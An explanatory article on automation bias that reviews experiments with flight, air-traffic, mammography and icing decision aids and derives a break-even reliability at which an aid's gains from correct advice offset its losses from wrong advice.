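# How wrong machine advice lowers the accuracy of human decisions, and whether laboratory results hold for rare decisions

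## What wrong advice does to a decision, and how the loss is measured

A decision aid is a machine that alerts a person to a problem or recommends what to do, and leaves the decision to the person. Examples include smoke detectors, satellite navigation, drug-interaction warnings in pharmacy software and AI systems that suggest a diagnosis to a doctor. Some aids only alert, such as the light in a car's wing mirror that comes on when another vehicle is in the blind spot. Others recommend an action, as a navigation system does at every junction. Many aids do both.

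Each function can lead to a different mistake. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a mirror light stays dark because the sensor has missed a motorcycle, and the driver changes lanes without looking over their shoulder. A commission error is following a machine's instruction when it is wrong and other available information shows it, as when a driver follows the navigation system past a no-entry sign into the wrong end of a one-way street. Both drivers could have caught the mistake through verification, which means looking at independent information before accepting the machine's output. Automation bias is relying on that output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself.

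Complacency means checking an automated task less than its actual reliability warrants. A missed fault does not by itself prove complacency, because someone who checks a nearly perfect gauge once an hour may be checking it often enough. People show the opposite error, algorithm aversion, when they reject correct machine advice.

Concern about these errors began in aviation and process control. In the early 1980s, Earl Wiener, who studied the automation of airline cockpits, wrote about crews who relied on it too much. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who had worked on industrial process control, argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that automating most of a job leaves the operator with whatever the designers could not automate: long, tiring monitoring, and rare emergencies that call for skills the operator no longer practises. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced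 the idea of automation bias in 1996. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the term to AI systems. Researchers still discuss what the term means. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) discuss both a "cognitive heuristic" account and an "overtrust" account.

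A count of such errors does not show that the machine caused them, because people also overlook gauges and road signs when they have no machine. An aid that causes a few new mistakes may also prevent a larger number of others. To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to give the same cases to people with the machine and people without it.

### A flight task with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made that comparison in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Skitka's final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, *Automation*, gives the full design and the scores.

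Eighty undergraduates took part, half with an aid and half without. Each sat alone at a 486 personal computer with a joystick and a box of buttons, and completed eight simulated flights of 8 minutes and 20 seconds. The screen had four parts. In one, the student used the joystick to keep a drifting target circle centred on a symbol for the aircraft, which took constant attention. In another, a small square moved slowly across a map, and each time it passed a red or blue triangle, the student pressed the matching button to simulate radioing a position to the tower. A third part held four gauges. When one gauge moved into its red zone, the student had to press its button, but when three went red together, the student had to press a reset button instead. If the student did not respond, the gauge returned to a safe value after ten seconds.

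The fourth part of the screen showed the aid's messages, which announced an event and recommended a response. Only the aided group received them. The aid was very simple by later standards, and the experimenters had fixed its failures in advance. It handled 88 of the session's 100 events correctly. On six it gave no message, and on the other six it gave a wrong directive that the gauges or the map contradicted.

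The experimenters had told the aided students that the aid could miss events and give faulty information, but that all the other instruments were always accurate. Afterwards, every aided student still knew that the instruments had been accurate. Students could therefore find the right answer by looking at the right part of the screen.

The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without a message, compared with an average of 0.18 for the unaided students, who faced the same events. The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong directives. Only one student followed none of them, and 46% followed at least five.

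The aided students did this even though they underestimated the machine's reliability. On a questionnaire after the flights, they put it at about 81% for alerts and 82% for directives, on average, when the true figure was 94% for each. The aid also did not free their attention for other work. They tracked the moving circle no better than the unaided group and rated the session as equally difficult.

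Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. The aid was right far more often than it was wrong, and its correct prompts helped students respond to many events that the unaided students missed.

One figure in the NASA report needs correcting. Skitka's discussion gives the aided group 65% accuracy on the six unflagged events, but the group missed an average of 2.44, which makes its accuracy 59%. Later reviews use 59%, and the group's total score adds up only with that figure. The 65% may have come from the result for the wrong directives, since 3.92 out of six is 65%.

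Accounts of the experiment reach opposite conclusions. According to the summary of the journal article by Skitka and colleagues, participants without automation out-performed those with it. That matches the results for the events on which the aid failed, but over all 100 events, the totals in the NASA report show that participants with the aid did better. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a trade-press article, treated the disparity as grounds for alarm about modern cockpits. Whether the aid was harmful depends on how much weight the failures get, so its benefits and harms need to be measured separately.

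### Gain, loss and break-even reliability

Reliability, or *r*, is the share of cases in which the machine's advice is right. Unaided accuracy is how often people decide correctly on the same cases without the machine. The gain when right, *G*, is aided accuracy minus unaided accuracy on the cases where the machine is right. The loss when wrong, *L*, is unaided accuracy minus aided accuracy on the cases where the machine is wrong.

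The table gives the scores in the flight task. The means for unflagged events, events with correct advice and the whole session come from Skitka; the other entries are calculated from those means.

| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.03 (94.4%) | 71.85 (81.6%) | +12.7 |
| No message | 6 | 3.56 (59%) | 5.82 (97%) | −38 |
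| Wrong directive | 6 | 2.08 (35%) | about 6 (about 100%) | about −65 |
| All | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +5.0 |

The NASA report does not give a separate score for the unaided group on the six events with a wrong directive. Subtracting the other scores from the total gives 6.01, slightly above the maximum of six. This may be because the statistical test for missed events included fewer participants than the other tests. The entry is therefore approximate, though it is very unlikely to be far off.

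Aided accuracy over all cases is a weighted average. The score on cases where the machine is right counts with weight *r*, and the score on cases where it is wrong counts with weight 1 − *r*. Unaided accuracy on the same cases breaks up in the same way. Subtracting the unaided average from the aided one leaves

net effect = *r* × *G* − (1 − *r*) × *L*

In the flight task, *G* is about 12.7 points. Over all 12 failures, the aided students got 5.64 events right and the unaided students about 11.83, so *L* is about 52 points. With *r* at 0.88, the formula gives 11.2 − 6.2, a net gain of 5 points, which is the difference between the two groups' total scores.

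Setting the net effect to zero gives the break-even reliability, at which gains and losses cancel:

break-even reliability = *L* / (*L* + *G*)

In these data, the aid had to be right about 80% of the time to break even, because one failure cancelled the benefit of roughly four correct messages. The break-even point would be about 75% if the only failures had been missing messages, and about 84% if they had all been wrong directives.

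These values are less exact than they look. The unaided students scored about 99% on the 12 events where the aid failed and 82% on the other 88, a difference that the concepts of gain and loss don't explain. Lenient scoring may account for some of it, because on the six unflagged events any button press counted as noticing, even if it was the wrong button. If the unaided students had also scored 82% on the 12 failures and the aided score were unchanged, *L* would be about 35 points and the break-even reliability about 73%.

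*G* could also have been larger. The unaided students missed 18% of the events on which the aid was right, and the aid recovered only about two thirds of that shortfall. People under-use good advice in other tasks too. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants judged whether a signal was present, with and without an aid that gave a verdict and an estimate of its certainty. An unbiased detector as sensitive as the aid would be right about 93% of the time. Yet participants using the aid performed close to the least efficient of the researchers' comparison models, and they combined their own judgements with the aid's much less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs. Every correct message that a person ignores lowers *G*, and so raises the reliability that the aid needs.

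So far every error has counted the same. But the event that a machine fails to recognise may be the one that matters most, because designers build aids around the problems they expect. Suppose, as an invented example, that an error on a case where the advice is wrong is ten times as serious as an error on any other case. *L* is then multiplied by ten, and the break-even reliability rises from about 80% to about 98%. The aid in the flight task, at 88% reliability, would then do much more harm than good. Even a factor of about 1.8 would cancel its benefit.

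The calculation treats *G* and *L* as fixed, but *L* may depend on how rarely the machine fails. The students met 12 failures in 67 minutes. Almost none of these was a first failure, meaning the first error a person sees from a machine that has so far been right. The same 52 points may not apply to an aid that fails once a year. Whether they would apply to pilots, or to doctors with an AI system, is a question of transfer (whether a result from one setting holds in another).

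Outside the laboratory, an aid's reliability *r* can be as hard to obtain as *L*. The experimenters chose *r* in the flight task, but elsewhere it has to come from a record of cases in which somebody later established the right answer. The same record also gives the outcome base rate, which is how often an event or a correct decision has occurred in past cases of the same kind. Without such a record, people can only guess how reliable an aid is and whether its reliability is above the break-even point.

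### Estimates from many experiments

Human-factors researchers often quote a reliability threshold of about 70%, from a 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon. *Separation Management*, a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), describes how Wickens and Dixon arrived at it. They collected 16 studies in which people had access to all the raw information, knew that the aid was imperfect and, in some condition, worked without it. These studies yielded 35 comparisons between aided and unaided performance. They scored each comparison 1 if the aid helped by a statistically significant margin, −1 if it hurt by such a margin, 0 if there was no significant difference, and in a few cases 2 or −2. A straight line fitted through the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70.

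Rein and colleagues give the 95% confidence interval for that figure as 63% to 77%. The figure is sometimes reported with a standard error of 14 points, which would widen the interval to about 43% to 97% and make the estimate nearly useless. Rein and colleagues' interval is 14 points wide, so someone may have mistaken its width for the standard error.

The scoring relies on statistical significance, which depends on the number of participants, so a trivial difference in a large study can score 1 while a substantial difference in a small one scores 0. Rein and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with effect sizes, which express the difference between two averages in units of the spread of the scores. They wanted to know how accurate a program that predicts conflicts between aircraft must be before it helps air traffic controllers, and from 12 studies and 34 comparisons they obtained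 a crossover at 0.65, with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 0.72.

That interval is wide, and the 70% estimate is uncertain, because only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without those two studies, there would be no crossover to estimate. Reliability accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the effects, and aids of nearly equal reliability had opposite effects. In an experiment on operating drones, aids that were 64% reliable lowered performance. In an artificial visual search task, an aid that was 67% reliable raised it by about three times the spread of the scores.

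The formula leads us to expect this, because break-even reliability depends on *G* and *L*, which vary with how well people do the task alone, how much a correct message helps, and how easily they can check a wrong one. A person who would miss most targets unaided has a lot to gain from a mediocre aid and little to lose. The students in the flight task could read the gauges almost perfectly whenever they looked, so they had a lot to lose. Their 80% is compatible with the pooled 70%, which is an average over visual search, driving, flying and other tasks, and includes some comparisons that measure speed instead of accuracy. The pooled figure is therefore a weak guide to whether to install a particular aid.

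The flight task shows that pooling can hide a large loss. Rein and colleagues entered the task as an effect of exactly zero at 88% reliability, marked as an estimate from incomplete reporting, but the NASA report gives a statistically significant gain of five points. They note that changing or removing their estimated values made no meaningful difference to the result. Even a correct entry would have hidden the 52-point loss, because a single number for the whole session cannot show both a gain on most events and a large loss on a few.

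People do not reliably stop using an aid when it falls below the threshold, wherever that threshold lies. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, which puts the threshold at around 75%, notes that people may keep depending on a poor aid even when they would do better to ignore it. A buyer or regulator can use the threshold to decide when an aid should be withdrawn, but not to predict when its users will stop relying on it.

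### Why an unaided group is necessary

The loss from wrong advice, *L*, is the error rate of people who see the advice minus the error rate of unaided people on the same cases. Suppose that doctors who see a wrong suggestion misdiagnose 40% of cases. If unaided doctors misdiagnose 35% of the same cases, *L* is 5 points, and most of the errors happened because the cases were hard. If unaided doctors misdiagnose only 5%, *L* is 35 points, and the suggestion caused most of the errors. Researchers need an unaided group to tell these situations apart.

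*L* cannot be calculated from Skitka's follow-up, because every participant had the aid. She gave 144 students the same kind of task, some working alone and some in pairs. On average they missed 1.85 of six unflagged events and followed 3.25 of six wrong directives. These results can be used to compare single students with pairs, or one kind of training with another. Using the 0.18 misses of the earlier unaided group as a baseline would be a rough substitute at best, since the follow-up had four flights and the first experiment had eight.

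Commission errors are also difficult to compare between groups. Skitka points out that an unaided group has a commission rate of zero by definition, because it receives no wrong directives to follow. She therefore reported these errors for the aided group only. Measuring *L* avoids this difficulty because it compares correct decisions on the same events, whatever form the errors take in each group.

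Aided and unaided accuracy must also be compared on the same cases. Machines often fail on the cases that people find hard too, such as a faint shadow on an X-ray. An experimenter who compared unaided accuracy over all cases with aided accuracy on the machine's failures alone would count the difficulty of those cases as an effect of the machine's advice. An experimenter may also plant the machine's errors on easy cases, where people would almost never go wrong by themselves. *L* is then large and correct for those cases, but it may be much smaller for the errors that a real machine makes.

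Many studies do not meet these requirements. Rein and colleagues excluded four of the 16 studies in Wickens and Dixon's synthesis because the condition without automation was not comparable enough to the condition with it. One of the four was a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, among the best-known in the field. Rein and colleagues excluded three more because they compared the unaided group only with an average over several aids of different reliability. A recent medical trial of wrong AI advice also falls short, because it has no unaided group.

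Some experimenters have each person decide alone first, then show the machine's advice and ask for a final answer. The first answer measures the same person's unaided accuracy on the same case, so the experiment needs only half as many people as one with a separate unaided group. But by the time people see the advice, they have already searched and weighed the evidence, which automation bias leads people to skip. This method therefore probably understates the loss in accuracy when the advice is on the screen from the start.

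## Missing problems that the machine does not flag

In Skitka's flight task, students with the aid missed far more of the events it did not flag than students without the aid did, although both groups had the same gauges and map. The usual explanation is that an aid changes what people pay attention to.

Someone with a new aid may at first watch the independent display as well. But the aid works, and they rarely find anything on the display that the aid has not already flagged. They shift their attention to tasks that need it constantly, such as steering, and look at the display less often or without taking in what it shows. If the aid then misses a fault, no alert draws their attention back, and the fault passes unnoticed or grows worse.

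An hour with a missed fault can look the same to an operator as an hour with no faults. Unless the fault has visible consequences or someone points it out later, the operator learns nothing from it and has no reason to check more often.

If this account is right, people should miss more faults when other work competes for their attention, and also once they are used to the aid.

### Competing tasks and constant reliability

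Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested both predictions. Forty people flew a simplified flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They manually kept the aircraft on target and managed its fuel, while also watching for system malfunctions. An automated routine did most of the monitoring, but participants were supposed to catch any malfunctions it missed.

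The experimenters varied the routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected. For some participants, reliability stayed constant at either a high or a low level. For others, it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. Participants with constant reliability caught 33% of the malfunctions that the routine missed, while those with alternating reliability caught 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

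In a second experiment, people whose only task was monitoring caught nearly all of the routine's failures, whether its reliability was constant or varied.

The failures were therefore easy enough to see. Tiredness is not a good explanation either, because the people whose automation alternated in reliability worked for just as long. The results fit an explanation in which workload and habit act together. People doing three tasks at once have to take attention away from something. If the automation performs the same way for 20 minutes, they can settle into a habit of rarely checking the gauges and stop reconsidering it. If its performance changes every ten minutes, a run of failures regularly interrupts the habit. This is an interpretation, since the experimenters measured what people detected and not how they decided when to look. But the effect evidently did not require an excellent record,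 because some of the participants with constant automation had a version that was unreliable throughout.

The 49-point gap between the two groups shows how much the pattern of a machine's failures can affect detection rates. The gap does not measure the loss when wrong (*L*), because both groups had the automation. A detection rate of 33% also does not by itself prove complacency.

A few years earlier, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had looked for the effect in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* and found hardly any sign of it. They worked for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which was planning automated aids for its controllers, and they expected controllers to come to depend on such aids and search less for themselves.

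Forty paid students each spent two hours at a simulated radar console. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, each with a small block of text giving its altitude and speed. From time to time, three Xs replaced an altitude to indicate a broken transponder, and the student had to respond. The student also had to find any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path. This was much harder because it meant constantly comparing altitudes.

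Half of the students had an aid that announced these pairs. The experimenters warned these students that the aid would probably miss a few and that they had to act as its backup. It missed two of the 24 pairs in a session, one after about 15 minutes and the other near the end. Students had 90 seconds to notice each one.

Students caught 35 of the 40 pairs that the aid missed (two for each of 20 students) when they used it, and 36 of the same 40 without it. *L* was therefore a negligible 2.5 points, although with so few events the true loss could have been as high as about 15 points. Nobody in either group missed the early pair.

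The aid did slow people down the first time it failed. Students who had it took 28.2 seconds on average to find the early pair, against 14.1 seconds for students without it. A few very slow students account for part of that difference. By the end of the session the two groups took about equally long, 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, mostly because the unaided students had become slower. Thackray and Touchstone had instead predicted that the aid would do more harm as the session went on.

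The results probably differ because of the other work people had to do. In the flight simulation, tracking and fuel management made people look away from the automated task. At the radar console, searching for Xs made the students look across the same blocks of text that contained the altitudes. Students with the aid found the Xs as quickly as students without it, so they had evidently not stopped scanning. They may have compared altitudes less while they scanned, which would explain why they were slow to notice the first failure but did not miss it. The warning about the aid's failures probably mattered less, because Skitka gave her students a similar warning and they still missed many events.

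In a 1997 paper on the use and misuse of automation, Parasuraman and Riley listed workload, the automation's reliability and consistency, and how noticeable its displays are among the factors that affect monitoring. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and simple practice does not overcome it.

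### Pilots and air traffic controllers

Most of these participants were not professionals, and they had only a few hours in a laboratory to learn how to supervise a machine. Trained operators might have better habits, but they also have more experience with reliable machines, which could make them check less.

Galster and Parasuraman (2001) tested licensed pilots in a flight simulator with an engine-warning system of the kind used in real cockpits. The system detected most engine faults but occasionally missed one. The pilots caught fewer faults when they had the system than when they monitored the engine themselves.

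Air traffic controllers showed a similar loss. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system in which controllers would share decisions with pilots. An aid warned the controllers of upcoming conflicts between aircraft. In the first experiment the aid was reliable, and the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload than without it. In the second experiment the aid was imperfect, and the controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

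Eye tracking provided more direct evidence for the attention account than missed events, from which experimenters can only infer that people looked less. Controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often with the aid than when they worked manually. But the comparison of detection rates rests on a single conflict, so it is better evidence that the loss occurs in professionals than of how large it is.

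A more recent experiment found that the loss depends on what signs of trouble remain for a pilot to notice. Van Den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, had 20 professional pilots fly a simulated Piper Seneca, a light aircraft with two propellers. The autopilot controls the aircraft and gives no advice, so it is not a decision aid, but the situation is similar because the pilot has to notice a fault while the automation carries on and no warning sounds. Each pilot faced two slowly developing faults, once on autopilot and once flying by hand.

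In one scenario, an engine lost power over a minute. Pilots noticed after about 20 seconds, whether they flew on autopilot or by hand. On autopilot, 13 of the 20 first noticed a falling pressure reading on the engine display, compared with seven when they flew by hand. Van Den Eijkel and colleagues say this supports the idea that the autopilot freed attention for the instruments. The aid in Skitka's task had no such benefit.

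In the other scenario, ice built up and gradually pushed the aircraft's nose upwards. No instrument showed this clearly. The autopilot corrected for it by moving the control column forward, until the column could move no further and the aircraft began to stall. Eight of the 20 pilots noticed the problem only at the stall when using the autopilot, compared with two when flying by hand. The average difference in detection time was about eight seconds, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058).

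Of the 13 pilots who kept their hands on the column while the autopilot was flying, two noticed the icing only at the stall, compared with six of the seven who did not hold it. The pilots chose whether to hold the column, so the more watchful ones may have been more likely to do so. Still, the column's movement was the main sign that anything was wrong, and pilots who were holding it could feel the movement without looking. The pilots had more reason to expect trouble than they would on a normal flight, since six of the eight flights in the experiment contained a fault.

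### Looking without noticing

Eye movements explain only some omission errors. Duley and colleagues (1997) put the display for the automated task in the same place as the one for manual tracking. People who were steering no longer had to look away to see the automated task, but they still missed failures of the automation.

A person can look straight at a gauge while thinking about something else. Eye tracking cannot record whether they compare the reading with what it should be, so a study that counts glances may overestimate how much people check. Moving an important gauge to the middle of the screen makes checking easier but does not ensure that anyone checks.

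People can also miss a problem while they are actively in control. In the icing scenario, the two pilots who flew by hand and noticed the problem only at the stall seem to have been correcting the rising nose all along without realizing it.

### Unmarked cancers on mammograms

Pilots and controllers do several tasks at once, while film readers, who check breast X-rays (mammograms) for signs of cancer, do only one. If omission errors came only from competing tasks, film readers should make few of them.

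In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied British film readers who used R2 ImageChecker, a program that marked suspicious areas on a mammogram. The readers had to judge for themselves what the marked areas were and decide whether to recall each woman for further tests.

In an earlier clinical trial with 50 readers and 180 cases, the program had made no significant difference to how many cancers the readers recalled or how many healthy women they recalled unnecessarily. But the program had failed to mark the cancer correctly in only about 16 of the cases. Alberdi and colleagues therefore put together a new set of 60 cases, half of them cancers. The program had marked only the wrong places on 11 of the 30 cancers and had placed no marks on another nine. The experimenters did not tell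 the readers that the program would do so much worse than in the trial.

Twenty readers from the trial examined the set with the program's marks. They recalled so few of the cancers that the experimenters suspected the cases might simply be hard. The experimenters then gave the same set, without marks, to 19 readers who had not seen it. The table shows how often each group made the correct decision, with the cases grouped by what the program had done.

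| Cases | Number | Correct with the program's output | Correct without it | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% | −9 |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% | −13 |
| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 21% | 46% | −25 |
| Normal, with marks | 12 | 92% | 87% | +5 |
| Normal, no marks | 18 | 94% | 88% | +6 |

On unmarked cancers, accuracy fell from 46% without the program's output to 21% with it. Accuracy was low even without the output because many of these cancers were hard to find. Six experienced readers later re-examined the cancers, knowing where each one was, and from their answers the experimenters concluded that six of the 30 were probably invisible on the films. Excluding those six, accuracy was 54% without the output and 33% with it, still a loss of 21 points.

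Something other than the program may explain part of the difference. The experimenters planned the second group after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers to the groups at random. The readers with the program also did worse on the cancers it had marked correctly, even though those marks should have helped them, and better on the normal cases. This suggests that they were somewhat more reluctant to recall anyone. The nine-point shortfall on correctly marked cancers was not statistically significant, but subtracting it from the 25 points gives a more cautious estimate of 16 points for the effect of missing marks. Lack of skill is a less likely explanation, because 12 of the 20 readers with the program were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it.

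The program marks too much, which probably helps explain why a missing mark makes readers less likely to recall a woman with cancer. In an earlier evaluation, it detected about 90% of cancers but placed an average of two marks on each case. Readers who see marks on most healthy women learn that a mark means little. Films without marks are less common, so they seem more informative.

In the trial, readers could reasonably infer that an unmarked film was probably normal. Each set of 60 cases contained between six and 11 unmarked normal cases and only one or two unmarked cancers, so roughly 15% of the unmarked cases were cancers, compared with a third of all cases. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases, or a third, were cancers. Readers who had learned that lesson in the trial were now applying it to unmarked films that were about twice as likely to show cancer.

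Few of the readers seem to have noticed the change. Only ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four of those ten thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial, and five found its marks more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways a missing mark could lead to a missed cancer. Readers may have looked less carefully at films without marks and stopped searching too early, which would be the same lapse of attention as in the cockpit. Or they may have found the suspicious area, been unsure about it, and taken the missing mark as a sign that it was harmless. In that case, the error came after they had noticed the area, when they used a program designed to help them find abnormalities as if it could also rule them out.

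The data from the earlier trial give some support to the second possibility. Each reader judged every case twice, once with the program and once without. Readers who were unsure about a normal case without the program tended to move towards the correct decision, no recall, when they had it. They showed no such shift for cancers. Some of this may be chance, because readers often change their minds between two viewings of the same film. But if the absence of marks did reassure readers, it spared some healthy women further tests, and it would be harmful when the unmarked film showed a cancer.

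The experiment cannot show how many cancers such programs cause readers to miss in clinics, because the experimenters deliberately filled the set with the program's failures. It does show that omission errors can arise without competing work. The two explanations call for different remedies. More time for each film would help readers who stop searching too soon. Readers who find the abnormality and then dismiss it would need to know how often the program leaves a cancer unmarked.

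## Following a wrong instruction: pilots and operators under time pressure

When a machine fails to flag a fault, people have to find it themselves, whereas a wrong instruction gives them something definite to do, often with an alarm and a reason to hurry. For example, a cockpit message that an engine is on fire is hard to miss, and pilots practise responding to it by closing the throttle, cutting off the fuel and using the extinguisher. If the message is false, the gauges that show a healthy engine are easier to overlook, because they make no noise and look the same as they have all flight.

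A pilot can follow a false message without looking at the gauges, which Jovchevski and colleagues call "weak" automation bias. A pilot can also look at the gauges, see normal readings and explain them away, for instance by blaming a broken sensor.

Cutting off the fuel then hides the mistake, because the engine cools whether or not it was burning, and the gauges look as they would after a real fire had gone out. Restarting an engine takes time, and a crew has little reason to restart one they believe was on fire.

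Pilots memorise the opening steps of some emergency checklists so that they can act before finding the page. According to *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items*, an operator who acts before analysing the situation may make it worse and make the original failure harder to identify. The paper also describes confirmation bias, the tendency to attend to cues that support a belief and discount cues that contradict it. A pilot who has just acted on a message may therefore discount signs that it was wrong.

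Electronic displays also take effort to check. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* contrasts them with cues in the physical world, such as size, colour and smell, which people can often judge intuitively. An experienced pilot can see that it is time to descend by looking out of the window, but has to find and compare the other engine readings to decide whether a fire message fits them.

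### The wrong engine and the false fire message

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, gave crews in a flight simulator an engine problem. By Skitka's account, automated monitoring indicated severe damage to one of the two engines, while the traditional instruments pointed to the other. Some crews used a paper checklist and others used one of two electronic versions. Of the crews whose electronic checklist sensed the state of the aircraft, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using paper.

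The 50-point difference compares two kinds of checklist, not an instruction with no instruction, so it is not a loss when wrong (*L*). It probably arises because a crew with a paper checklist has to look at the aircraft's instruments to complete each step, while a crew with the electronic version can read the aircraft's state off the checklist. Mosier and colleagues also compared crews who worked from memory with crews who used a checklist, and concluded that working from memory discouraged information gathering too. So automation is only one of the things that can lead pilots to follow a procedure routinely without checking the aircraft's state.

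The false fire message comes from a later experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reported in *Automation Bias* (1998). The participants were professional pilots used to "glass cockpits", which have electronic screens instead of most dials. They flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The warning system was conventional, and the experimenters programmed its errors.

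Some of those errors were omissions, such as a failure without an alert, and the pilots missed 55% of them. Each pilot also received one false message that an engine was on fire. According to Aviation Today, the experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of an engine fire during flight preparation.

Every pilot shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They had heard this rule again shortly before the flight, so ignorance of it cannot explain the shutdowns.

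When the pilots described in the questionnaire how they had decided, 67% also remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire, although the simulator had shown none. They may have glanced at the instruments and seen what they expected, or they may not have looked and filled the gap later when asked for their reasons. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities, but both make pilots' own accounts a poor way to find out whether they checked. A pilot who remembers a confirming sign also has no reason to suspect a mistake or to check more carefully next time.

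### Whether people fail to look or fail to believe

As with the unmarked mammograms, the right remedy depends on whether people fail to look, or look and then dismiss what they see.

Skitka tried to separate the two by telling participants what the gauges showed, so they didn't need to look. She gave 70 students a written scenario based on the 1992 engine problem and asked them to imagine a bang, a smell of smoke and an aircraft that had become difficult to handle. The computer recommended shutting down engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Before going on, each student had to show that they understood both the computer's recommendation and the gauge readings.

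The students then made 18 choices between the engines. Each time, Skitka told them how often the computer was right and how often the gauges were right, with reliability at one of three levels from 50% upwards. She also varied whether the nearest airport was close or far. A choice that followed the computer scored +1 and one that followed the gauges scored −1. The average was 0.01, but it should have been well above zero if students discounted gauges in favour of computers. The students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and the distance to the airport made no difference.

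In that scenario, both sources called for a shutdown. Skitka wondered whether people follow machines because automated advice is usually to act, while gauges usually imply that nothing needs doing. She wrote a second scenario about a car. For some of the 69 students, the computer warned of engine trouble and the gauges were normal. For the others, the gauges showed the trouble and the computer reported none. The average across all choices was −0.01, so again there was no overall preference for the computer.

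Skitka concluded that commission errors in the flight task came from a failure to check, not from a tendency to discount the gauges. She did think some individuals were biased, because the averages in the engine scenario clustered around −0.33 and +0.33. A simpler explanation is that students sensibly followed the more reliable source and broke ties consistently. The computer and the gauges were equally reliable in six of the 18 choices. A student who chose the computer in every tie and the more reliable source otherwise would follow the computer 12 times and the gauges six times, for an average of exactly +0.33. Choosing the gauges in every tie would give −0.33.

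Her conclusion fits the flight task well, since every aided student knew that the instruments were always accurate and would probably have followed the gauges if they had looked at them. It is less certain for pilots, who aren't told how often a particular gauge is right and have to weigh it against the warning in seconds, with an alarm sounding.

People can also look at the right information and still give it too little weight. In *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, 24 participants each made 2,400 decisions about whether two aircraft would come too close, some by themselves and some with an aid that was right 90% of the time. In a mathematical model that closely fitted their decisions, a person gathers evidence for "conflict" and for "no conflict" until one side reaches a threshold, and the aid's advice slows the build-up of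 evidence for the opposite answer. The person still has to look at the aircraft before deciding, but when the advice is wrong, the evidence against it has to be stronger or last longer to reach the threshold first. This is milder than ignoring the display, but someone in a hurry may decide before enough of that evidence has built up.

### Ice on the wing or the tail

A pilot who acts on a false fire message may shut down an engine that the aircraft can fly without, but the wrong response to an icing emergency can cause the accident that the pilot is trying to prevent. Ice on the wing can make the wing stall, losing much of its lift, and the pilot then has to lower the nose. Ice on the tail can make the tail stall, and the pilot then has to pull the nose up. The two stalls are easy to confuse, and the remedy for one makes the other worse.

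Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested an aid for handling in-flight icing. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a "status" display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a "command" display that showed what to do about it. The experimenters decided when the aid would be wrong.

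Pilots stalled in 30% of the icing encounters without an aid, 18% with correct advice and 89% with wrong advice. If the unaided rate is a fair baseline for both kinds of encounter, correct advice lowers the stall rate by 12 percentage points and wrong advice raises it by 59. The aid must then be right about 83% of the time, or 59 / (59 + 12), to avoid increasing stalls overall. This break-even point is close to the 80% in the student flight task, although the pilots, the machine and the danger were all different. The calculation includes only stalls, not any other benefit of the aid.

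Wrong commands did more harm than wrong information about the ice. A command removes the need to choose an action. Pilots with a status display, which shows only where the ice is, still have to choose, and while choosing they may notice that the aircraft is not behaving as it should with ice there. Sarter and Schroeder recommended status displays for dangerous work unless an aid is perfectly reliable.

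McGuirl and Sarter (2006) studied the icing task again with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. They only partly reproduced the earlier pattern, so the 59-point loss is best treated as the result of one experiment rather than a general figure for pilots using icing aids.

They mainly wanted to know whether pilots would use the aid better if they knew its confidence in each judgement. The aid used a neural network, a program that learns to classify patterns from examples, which was small by current standards. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half had a display that continuously showed the aid's confidence in its current judgement. The pilots with this display had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working.

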